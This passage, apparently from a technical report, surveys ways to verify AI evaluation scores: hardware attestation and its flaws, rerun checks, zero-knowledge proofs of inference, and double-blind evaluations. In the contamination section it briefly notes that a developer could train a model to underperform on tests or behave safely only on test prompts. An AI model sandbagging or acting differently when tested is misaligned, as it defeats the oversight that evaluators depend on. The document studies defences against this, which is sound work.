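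AMD's SEV-SNP, to which PAL*M could be adapted, had a similar problem. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports using only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the firmware updates that fix the flaw.

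Unlike the physical attacks, these flaws have patches, and verifiers can require them. A TDX quote includes a hash of the TDX module, so a verifier can reject quotes from versions with known flaws. An attestation made before anyone knew about a flaw is harder to judge. Its signature is still valid, but the verifier can no longer rule out that the host exploited the flaw at the time.

Other weaknesses threaten secrecy more than the accuracy of the score. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from a TDX virtual machine by watching how it used shared parts of the processor. Intel says careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this. For GPUs, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* finds that NVIDIA's system encrypts most of the data but not always the information around it, and that NVIDIA's proprietary components make independent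 analysis difficult.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can check the attestation of a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The finding matters to a test's owner who wants to upload confidential questions, but it does not cast doubt on a finished score, because the score's quote does not depend on a live connection.

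In October 2026 Intel announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX, with security updates continuing into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Laminator runs on SGX, so it will have to move to another platform. PAL*M runs on TDX, which Intel will keep developing, but an SGX enclave signs its attestation quotes, so PAL*M will need Intel's replacement for that enclave. Intel has promised better attestation for TDX but has not given a date.

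## Checking a measurement without trusted hardware

A verifier who does not trust the prover's hardware can rerun the model and compare the results, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the prover did the calculation correctly. Rerunning takes relatively little computing, but the verifier needs the weights. A proof can keep them secret, though two of the fastest proof systems of 2026 need roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model.

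An obstacle for both methods is that a language model can produce different text on two machines even when the weights, prompt and random seed are identical.

### Rounding errors and near-ties

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

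A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, the other requests in a batch can also affect which parts process a token.

Suppose a chatbot has written "This dose is" and gives two candidates for the next word raw scores of 12.50 for "safe" and 12.49 for "too". At temperature 0, the program picks "safe" because it has the higher score. On another machine, rounding errors reverse the order and the program picks "too". The model then continues from a different word, so one answer might read "This dose is safe for most adults" and the other "This dose is too high for most adults".

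A classifier makes one choice per input. Rounding changes its label only when the top two scores nearly tie, and the change affects no other input. If rounding altered one choice in 1,000, a classifier would change about 0.1% of its labels, while a language model that makes 500 choices per answer would have a 39% chance of producing a different answer.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which Qwen-3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. Thinking Machines also showed how to remove much of this variation with GPU routines whose results do not depend on the batch size. A verifier with the same chip and software can then rerun the model and require an exact match, but has to allow for some rounding error if either is different.

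### Rerunning with a tolerance

DiFR uses the fact that most current software samples text by adding random noise to each token's raw number and picking the highest total. The noise follows a distribution that makes each token win as often as its probability requires. If both sides use the same seed, they add the same noise, and only rounding errors should separate their results. The check goes like this:

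1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed seed and settings.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. Because the text already exists, the model can process many tokens at once, often three to five times as fast as generating them.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded noise and finds the token it would have picked.
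4. The verifier calculates how far the provider's token falls short of that one:

gap = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted machines.

Here ℓ is a token's raw score, g is its noise, T is the temperature, v is the token the verifier chooses, and c is the token the provider claims to have sampled. If v and c are the same, the gap is zero. A gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 probably means that something else changed. The verifier always follows the provider's text, so one mismatch does not affect the comparison of later tokens.

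In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method separated honest answers from those of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reliably detected a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens, even when the honest runs came from different kinds of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between two kinds of GPU made the change in temperature harder to detect.

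A 500-question test produces plenty of tokens to detect a change that affects every answer. But a few altered answers can be lost in an average, so a verifier checking a score should also look at the largest individual gaps.

An earlier method, TOPLOC, does not need the seed. The provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's final layer, and the verifier recalculates them, allowing for small differences. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its single threshold fails to catch small changes such as compressed weights. TOPLOC also cannot show that the model wrote the text, so it is not enough on its own to prove a test score. A developer could write correct answers by hand, run the model over them and send a genuine record.

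With either method, the verifier needs the weights, the prompts and the answers, and DiFR also requires the seed and sampling settings. The methods therefore suit open-weight models, or a regulator to whom a developer has given a secret model. Such a verifier could rerun the whole test, but checking the developer's existing answers is faster and avoids paying people to rate a new set.

### From proofs of answers to a proof of a score

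A zero-knowledge proof replaces the rerun with a set of equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks. First, the prover commits to the weights and intermediate values. Second, for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation, a procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random challenges, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Third, for functions that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

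*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* applied such proofs to whole tests:

1. The developer converts the model into equations and commits to its weights.
2. The developer runs the test normally and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each input, the developer proves that the model with this weight hash gives the saved output.
4. The developer packages the proofs into an evaluation attestation.

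The simplest package contains all of the model's answers. Anyone can then calculate the score or another metric, such as accuracy for each group of people, but competitors could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. An additional proof can hide the answers and reveal only the score, but it then has to show that the scoring was done correctly too. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. For a coding test, the developer would have to prove that it ran the generated program correctly, and scoring with a judge model would require proofs of that model's outputs as well.

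The 2024 system worked only for small models. Proving one output took 0.3 seconds for a digit classifier with 3,600 parameters, but proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. At this rate, proving a test with 500,000 tokens would take one machine about 44 years, although the developer could prove many tokens in parallel. Randomness was also a problem, so for one image generator the researchers avoided the random step and proved only the part that turns a list of numbers into a picture.

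### What proofs cost in 2026

Published proving speeds are easy to misread because they depend on how many tokens each proof covers. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a new 803-second proof for every token. A prover that waits for the finished text can cover all of its tokens in one pass, as the verifier does in DiFR.

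The times in the table are per token processed, including prompt tokens. Xia and colleagues collected the figures for zkLLM, zkGPT and Attestable, and warn that differences in hardware, security level and input length prevent direct comparison.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 0.39 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.68, assuming 32 tokens |
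| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.34 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 0.70 |
| Attestable (company figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.019 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.009 |

The proofs also differ in how much of the inference they cover. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *zkGPT* that they can prove GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkGPT handles only a single token and that zkLLM concentrates on particular components. Their proofs cover whole replies and take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify.

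FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic and outside collaborators released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens per second. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the proof manageable. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

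The 110 tokens are those the model processes, and in the main benchmark the proof checked only one generated token per request. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed. A test score needs this fuller check because otherwise most of an answer could have come from another source.

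Suppose a test has 500 prompts, and each prompt and its answer together take up 1,000 tokens. At 0.02 seconds per token, the proofs take

500 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

At DeepProve's speed for Gemma 3, the same test would take about four days, and Gemma 3 is around a hundred times smaller than the models that reach 0.02.

A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check with 24 processor threads. The 500 proofs would fill 9.4 GB and take 2.4 hours to check one after another. Checking a proof on a single thread takes only 21 seconds, so a machine with enough memory to check 24 at once could finish in about seven minutes. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes about 39 minutes.

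These proofs still take much more computation than ordinary use of the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard serving system, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a factor of 41 to 50. But a developer has to prove a test only once, whereas a public service would have to prove every reply. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so the 500-prompt test would cost about $8.

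Some tests are limited more by sequence length than by price. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, so it cannot cover a model that reasons at length before answering. Sable has proved a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds.

### Checking random parts

A prover can also save work by proving only some steps of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The prover commits to the values that pass between chunks, and then a random challenge selects which chunks it must prove. Proving the first chunk, the last and three others took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server.

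If one of the 161 other chunks is false, an audit has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of selecting it. This is enough to catch a provider that cheats on every request, since 160 separate audits would detect the cheating 95% of the time. It protects a test score poorly, because a developer can gain one percentage point on a 500-question test by faking five answers. If each fake needs only one false chunk, and the verifier audits every answer separately, the chance of catching at least one is about 9%.

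As with random seeds, someone other than the prover has to supply the challenge after the prover has committed. On GPT-2, Lim and Yong found that a prover that generates its own challenge can try again every 12.5 milliseconds until the selection misses the false chunk.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts the prover's work to milliseconds. The verifier follows random paths from the output back to the input and checks only the calculations along them. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method detected models that behaved very differently from the promised one. It offers less assurance against subtle changes and reveals some of the model's internal values.

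### The integer model and the served model

Rounding creates a different problem for proofs. Their equations have to hold exactly, so FlashProve, Sable, and Lim and Yong's system all convert the model into one that uses only whole numbers. The proof is about this integer model, while commercial services normally run the floating-point original.

A model's integer version often disagrees with the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and Lim and Yong measured about 85% for their system. If disagreements were independent across positions, 86.3% agreement would give a 20-token answer a 5% chance of matching completely. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched its top choice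 at every position.

A provider that serves the ordinary model therefore cannot use the integer model to prove its exact replies. A developer who only wants to attest a score can run the whole test on the integer model, but the score then applies only to that model. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg found that the integer and original versions scored within 1.6 points of each other on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Differences this small could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

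Converting a model to integers can also break it. Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it stored some important values with only 12 bits. Using about 24 bits fixed this. A proof for the broken version could still have been valid, because it would have shown only that this version ran correctly. A signed score should therefore identify the integer model, and the developer should report separately how closely that model matches the original.

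Integer arithmetic makes random sampling easier to prove. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the seed produces the number 0.62. The program picks the second token because 0.62 falls in that token's range, 0.5 to 0.8. Since the arithmetic is exact, only one token is correct. Sable can prove this step with a seed that depends on a value from the client. FlashProve covers only deterministic decoding, as Infobae notes, so it could not directly prove a score measured with ordinary random sampling.

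### FlashProve-Next

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove what the floating-point model did. Song is an independent researcher, and the project is separate from Anthropic's.

1. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions, sampling rule and permitted rounding errors.
2. The model answers a request in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while the software records intermediate values.
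3. The provider commits to this record and the answer.
4. A random challenge selects parts of the calculation and some of the generated tokens.
5. The provider proves that each selected calculation is accurate to within the permitted error and that each selected token follows the sampling rule.

Each check starts from the inputs the model actually used at that step, so rounding errors from earlier steps do not build up and the tolerance can be narrow. In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest calculations passed. When Song compressed the weights to 4 bits, every affected matrix multiplication failed, typically with errors hundreds of times larger than permitted.

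An honest provider can fail the check if its software does not match the commitment. In one test with the default settings of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results fell outside the tolerance because the library stored partial sums with too little precision. Using more precise arithmetic fixed this and slowed the service by 1% to 3%.

The committed sampling rule includes the temperature, top-p and a secret key that generates the random numbers. For each selected token, the proof recalculates the logits and allows for rounding error. The token passes if the rule would have chosen it under some permitted set of logits. This leaves a little freedom when tokens are nearly tied, because more than one can pass. In one simulation with fairly large rounding errors, an average of 2.6 tokens would have passed at each step.

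By default, the system makes 105 random checks in each of three pools: calculations for generated tokens, other calculations, and the choice of tokens. If half the items in a pool are wrong, the chance that all 105 checks miss them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The system makes this many checks because a provider could secretly retry a faulty proof many times. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that one would pass is below one in a trillion.

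The guarantee applies only when at least 50% of a pool is bad. Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the calculations, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response without violating the guarantee. In practice, 105 random checks would almost certainly catch a change that large, so the method is weak mainly against smaller changes.

Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer to a multiple-choice question, and the developer changes only the final letter, which is 0.5% of the tokens, from wrong to right. The chance that all 105 token checks miss the change is 0.995¹⁰⁵, or 59%, and the developer can retry if one catches it. Lowering the thresholds to 10% would require 2,073 checks in total and about 6.6 times as much computing, and the change would still go undetected about 3% of the time on each attempt.

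Song chose the thresholds to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, which makes most or all of the calculation incorrect. However, a test score can depend on one token, so a verifier should require a check of every generated token. Song also leaves out the case where a provider tries different random values to influence the sampling. For a test, those values would have to come from outside the provider, as with any other sampled score.

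The system is still slow. Its first version took about 65 minutes to prove a 152-token exchange with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A later version took 9.5 minutes per response on a larger GPU, with 153 checks and a challenge from outside. At that speed, 500 responses would take more than three days. Song also tested a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six checks.

### What stays secret and what the verifier trusts

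| Method | What stays secret from the verifier | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning with DiFR | Nothing | The tolerance separates honest rounding from cheating |
| *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* | The weights, and optionally the answers | The cryptography and the conversion of the model into equations |
| FlashProve | The weights | The cryptography and the verification program |
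| Sable | Nothing guaranteed | The cryptography and the verification program |
| Sampled chunks | Nothing guaranteed | The source of the challenge, the cryptographic setup and the unchecked chunks |
| FlashProve-Next | The weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning | The cryptography, the thresholds and the permitted rounding errors |

Some of these secrets are less secure than the table suggests. FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that proofs like Sable's would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, and recommends the system for open-weight models. In FlashProve-Next, even a failed proof could leak information, because whether rounding errors exceed the tolerance depends on hidden values. Song therefore wants honest proofs never to fail for numerical reasons.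 The faster version of the system still lacks a complete proof that it reveals nothing.

The programs that check the proofs can contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure. FlashProve's slow reference verifier has a formal guarantee, but the fast one people would normally use does not. Help Net Security reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code. Lim and Yong's prototype uses test parameters, and whoever generated them might be able to forge proofs. A real deployment would need parameters from a setup that no single party controls.

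## Evaluations in which weights and test questions both stay secret

With a zero-knowledge proof or PAL*M, a developer can keep its weights secret but still sees the test questions. If the test is new, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, which can spoil later results.

### Why a leaked test loses its value

Test questions can appear in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. It affects language models more than most classifiers. A bank building a loan model has a known set of past applications and can keep some out of training to use for testing. Developers of language models train on text from much of the public web, where people post and discuss test questions.

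Suppose a model would get 60% of a test right without having seen the questions, but a fifth of them were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. Its score will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and an attestation of that score would still be valid.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite work by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that test data leaked into roughly half of 31 models. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the inflation of test scores grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. According to *TRUCE* (2024), none of the methods for detecting contamination afterwards is foolproof, so test owners need to prevent it.

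Leaked test questions can also make a score misleadingly low. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the tasks could train a model to underperform on them, which would hide a dangerous ability. The developer could also train the model to behave safely only on the test prompts.

An evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's ordinary interface reveals each question to the company. The company may promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. The company could instead give the evaluator the weights, but these cost a great deal to train, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a company gave an outside evaluator the weights of a leading model in order to keep a test secret.

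Demand for outside testing is likely to grow because an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission annual independent audits from January 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

### Attestable Audits

In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge published a design in which the developer and the auditor both send their secrets to a TEE. It has three protocols:

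1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. The developer encrypts the model so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE makes a quantised copy, signs the hashes of both versions and returns the copy in encrypted form.
2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and signs it together with the hash of its own software. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test, releases a single overall result and shuts down.
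3. **Inference.** A member of the public sends an encrypted question to a TEE, which loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. The signed reply ties together the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

The TEEs publish their signed statements in a public log. The log contains hashes and results, so readers learn neither the weights nor the questions. The source code of the TEEs' software is also public.

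The log partly protects against selective reporting. In the audit protocol, the TEE publishes its first signed statement before it receives the model, so an abandoned audit leaves an entry without a result. But that entry doesn't identify the model or the test, so a verifier could not tell whose audit was abandoned.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, a summarisation test scored by embedding similarity, and a toxicity test scored by a classifier. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on two ordinary CPU servers and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

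| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the CPU and GPU scores to differences in precision and in context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Part of the 7.5-point gap on MMLU may also come from how they counted unreadable answers. About a tenth of the answers from the enclave were unreadable, and its accuracy without them was 57.4%. They give a second figure for the GPU, 54.6%, which seems to count unreadable answers as wrong. If so, the gap is 3.2 points when unreadable answers count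 as wrong and 1.5 points when they are excluded.

They attribute the smaller differences among the three CPU runs to random sampling. On MMLU, the highest and lowest of these scores are 4 points apart, or 20 questions out of 500. But the settings they list include a fixed seed, so rounding differences between the machines could also explain the gap. A verifier who knew the model, questions and seed might therefore still have failed to reproduce the 51.4%.

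The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU. It cost 2.2 times as much per token as the ordinary server with four cores, and 1.9 times as much as the one with eight. By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core server.

At these speeds, generating 500 answers of 256 tokens each would take about 19 hours in the enclave and 11 minutes on the GPU. The enclave run would still cost only about $7. Most of the delay comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU, and PAL*M's protected hardware includes one.

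Anyone who relies on a result from the prototype has to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each verifier can choose which to trust. This makes the score more credible, but a flaw in any one platform could expose the weights or test questions.

### The double-blind pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a similar approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial involved no real secrets, because the model was GPT-2 and the test was a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. Anthropic could also read the code that fed the questions to the model, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

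In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which the model's weights and the test questions were both real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a proprietary model near the frontier. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google had released a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its 2.5 family.

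Two organisations tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

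Both sides had to contribute code as well as data, and code can contain trade secrets. But an evaluator who cannot read Google's code cannot tell whether it will send the prompts to Google. OpenMined's software, PySyft, therefore lets each side hide parts of its code. A tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Such a list includes adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection.

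An evaluation goes like this:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the TEE. This side can switch the TEE off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the signed hashes of the software.
3. Each side uploads its files and code. Either may first share a dummy version, so that the other can make its own code compatible.
4. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
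5. The TEE runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

The pilot used a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The attested software included PySyft and Google's libraries for running Gemini. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

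In AVERI's test, AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them outside the TEE, so the hardware evidence covers how the model produced the responses but not how staff scored them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

Nobody has published a score. The technical report by Trask and colleagues also omits the number of prompts and the hashes of the weights and prompts. It refers to AILuminate's standard as version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

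Trask and colleagues list several limits:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list, but accepted this.
- Outsiders cannot rebuild the TEE's operating system and get the same hash, because the build process uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

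AVERI therefore had to trust Google on several points, although the purpose was to keep the prompts from Google. It also had to trust Google not to attack the machine, which was in Google's own data centres, where Google has physical access. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break the protection only by colluding with the chip maker, but TEE.fail shows that secrets can be extracted from TDX machines without the chip maker's help. Google would gain little by attacking its own servers for one set of safety prompts. A government's secret test of cyberattack skills would be a more tempting target, and should run on a machine that the developer does not control.

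Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the bottleneck, rather than computing power. They give a computing overhead of less than 5%, though this figure comes from NVIDIA's tests and not from the pilot. The next technical step is to connect many protected machines, since the largest models do not fit on one GPU.

### Keeping only one thing secret

Tests with public questions are simpler to run because only the weights need protection. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes a system that TikTok started in 2024 and has since released as open source. The developer loads a model into a TEE, and both sides agree on a test script, for example from a standard collection of benchmarks. The TEE runs the script and signs the result together with the hashes of the model and script.

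Both sides can read the script, so ManaTEE does not need PySyft's system for approving hidden code. Sun and Choi want users to be confident that nobody cherry-picked the results, but the signed hashes do not show how many times the developer ran the test. Sun and Choi give no measurements of speed or cost.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach in *P4Bench*, presented at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They publish the questions but hide the answers. The questions are mathematical problems with solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. In one type, the model must find the power x for which a number such as 3^x leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. For example, if 3^x must leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, then x = 3 works, because 27 = 3 × 7 + 6. With very large numbers, x is extremely difficult to find but still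 quick to check.

The developer submits a zero-knowledge proof that the model's answer is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer, so nobody has to trust an organiser to mark the test, and the answers do not leak into later training data.

A proof of this kind verifies the answer but not how it was produced. A developer could find the answer with conventional mathematical software and submit an equally valid proof, or train a model on solutions found that way. Showing that a language model produced the answer would take a separate proof of inference. The method also cannot measure the quality of medical advice, which no short calculation can check.

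Evaluators may also want to hide a model's name from the judge. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven language models grade three models' answers to 58 questions, first without names and then with them. No judge graded its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and graded model. On questions about the competition over computer chips, one judge, GLM 5.1, scored Sarvam M, an Indian model, 7 points higher when the name was shown.

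The evidence for a general bias is weak. Of the 18 pairs, 2 differed significantly at the 5% level on subjective questions and 1 did on factual questions. Chance alone would produce about one for each type of question. None of these three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons, which Pardasani and Singh leave to future work.

One proposal for proving that a judge scored blind is a "commit-and-reveal" procedure. The judge publishes a hash computed from its score and a random number on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. After the model's name is revealed, the judge publishes the score and random number, and a program checks them against the hash.

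This proves that the judge committed to its score before the name was officially announced. However, the judge could still have been given the name earlier or have recognised the model's style. Running the judge in a TEE and signing its full prompt would show whether the prompt contained the name. Pardasani and Singh plan to add TEEs but have not yet done so.

### Access to a model's internals

All these systems test a model by what it writes. Some questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability, may require access to its internal calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to weights and activations as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

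*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes running both the model and the evaluator's tools inside protected hardware. A standard interface would give the tools selected internal signals but not the weights. Separate controls would limit what information could leave the hardware.

Those limits matter because activations reveal far more than a test result. Suppose a layer produces 5,000 numbers per token, and an evaluator examines 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The raw activations would total 15 billion numbers. A lie detector like those Goyal and colleagues tested could process them inside the TEE and release only 3,000 verdicts, one per conversation.

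The proposal describes the protected hardware as ready for production, which is optimistic if the developer owns the machine. The interface is an untested design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a wider gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

### The cost of a hidden test

Outsiders cannot check a hidden test, as they can a public one, for wrong answers in the key or questions that have little to do with its stated subject. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 95%, and outsiders will not know that the lost points come from errors in the key.

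DualChem, released in October 2026, is an example of the trade-off. Scale AI developed its 600 chemistry questions with a US government centre and withheld them because models learn to do well on widely shared tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models were about 67% accurate. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but outsiders cannot check how many of the models' errors come from ambiguous questions.

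As Zhao and colleagues point out, the public has to trust the organiser of a private test to validate the questions, run the test, mark the answers and report the scores. A TEE can provide evidence for the running and reporting, and for the marking if a program does it, but someone still has to read the questions to validate them.

That reader could be an independent reviewer. *TRUCE* proposes that the test's owner show the test to auditors and give them and the developer a cryptographic commitment to it. The TEE later confirms that it is using the same test. Schnabl and colleagues similarly have the auditor agree on the questions and code with a regulator. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so it matters who pays the reviewer. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies, according to MINT Research, though it accepts free use of models from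 several of them, including Google DeepMind.

Another option is to publish a sample of the questions. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the test has public practice prompts for transparency and private prompts for official results. MLCommons designed the two sets to be statistically equivalent, so outsiders can judge the official prompts by reading the practice ones.

The organisation could support its claim of equivalence by running an open-weight model on both sets in a TEE. If each set had 1,000 prompts and the model failed about 10% of them, a difference of more than about 2.6 percentage points between the two failure rates would suggest that the sets are not equivalent. Similar scores would not rule out errors that both sets share, but readers could look for those in the practice set.

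The owner can also publish the questions once the test is no longer in use. If the original attestation included their hash, anyone can confirm that these are the questions the model answered and check them for mistakes. This works only if the owner keeps writing new questions, and errors may come to light long after people have relied on the score. If the attestation also includes a hash of the model's answers, and the developer agrees to release the answers, outsiders can calculate a corrected score.

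## Whether the deployed system is the one that was measured

An attested score applies only to one set of weights under one configuration. Suppose a company's medical model scored 70% on a 500-question test inside a TEE, and a hospital now offers the model as a chatbot. The hospital has added instructions about its services, a search of its patient leaflets and a filter on replies. Even if the weights match the attested hash, the test did not cover the system that patients are using.

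### What a hash of the weights reveals

| Difference in service | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? | Evidence that would |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Yes, if the program compresses the weights before hashing them | Hashes of the weights in use and of the loading code |
| Further fine-tuning | Yes, unless the changes are in a separate adapter | Hash of the adapter |
| System prompt | No | Hash of the prompt |
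| Decoding settings | No | The settings themselves |
| Filters | No | Proof that a named filter ran |
| Tools | No | Hash of each tool's code, or a signed copy of its results |
| Retrieved documents | No | Hash of the passages the model received |
| Conversation history | No | Hash of the whole session |
| Routing between models | No | The hash of the model that wrote each reply |

Some software reads full-precision weights from disk and compresses them while loading. A program that hashes the file before compression will report the hash of the full-precision weights while serving a compressed model.

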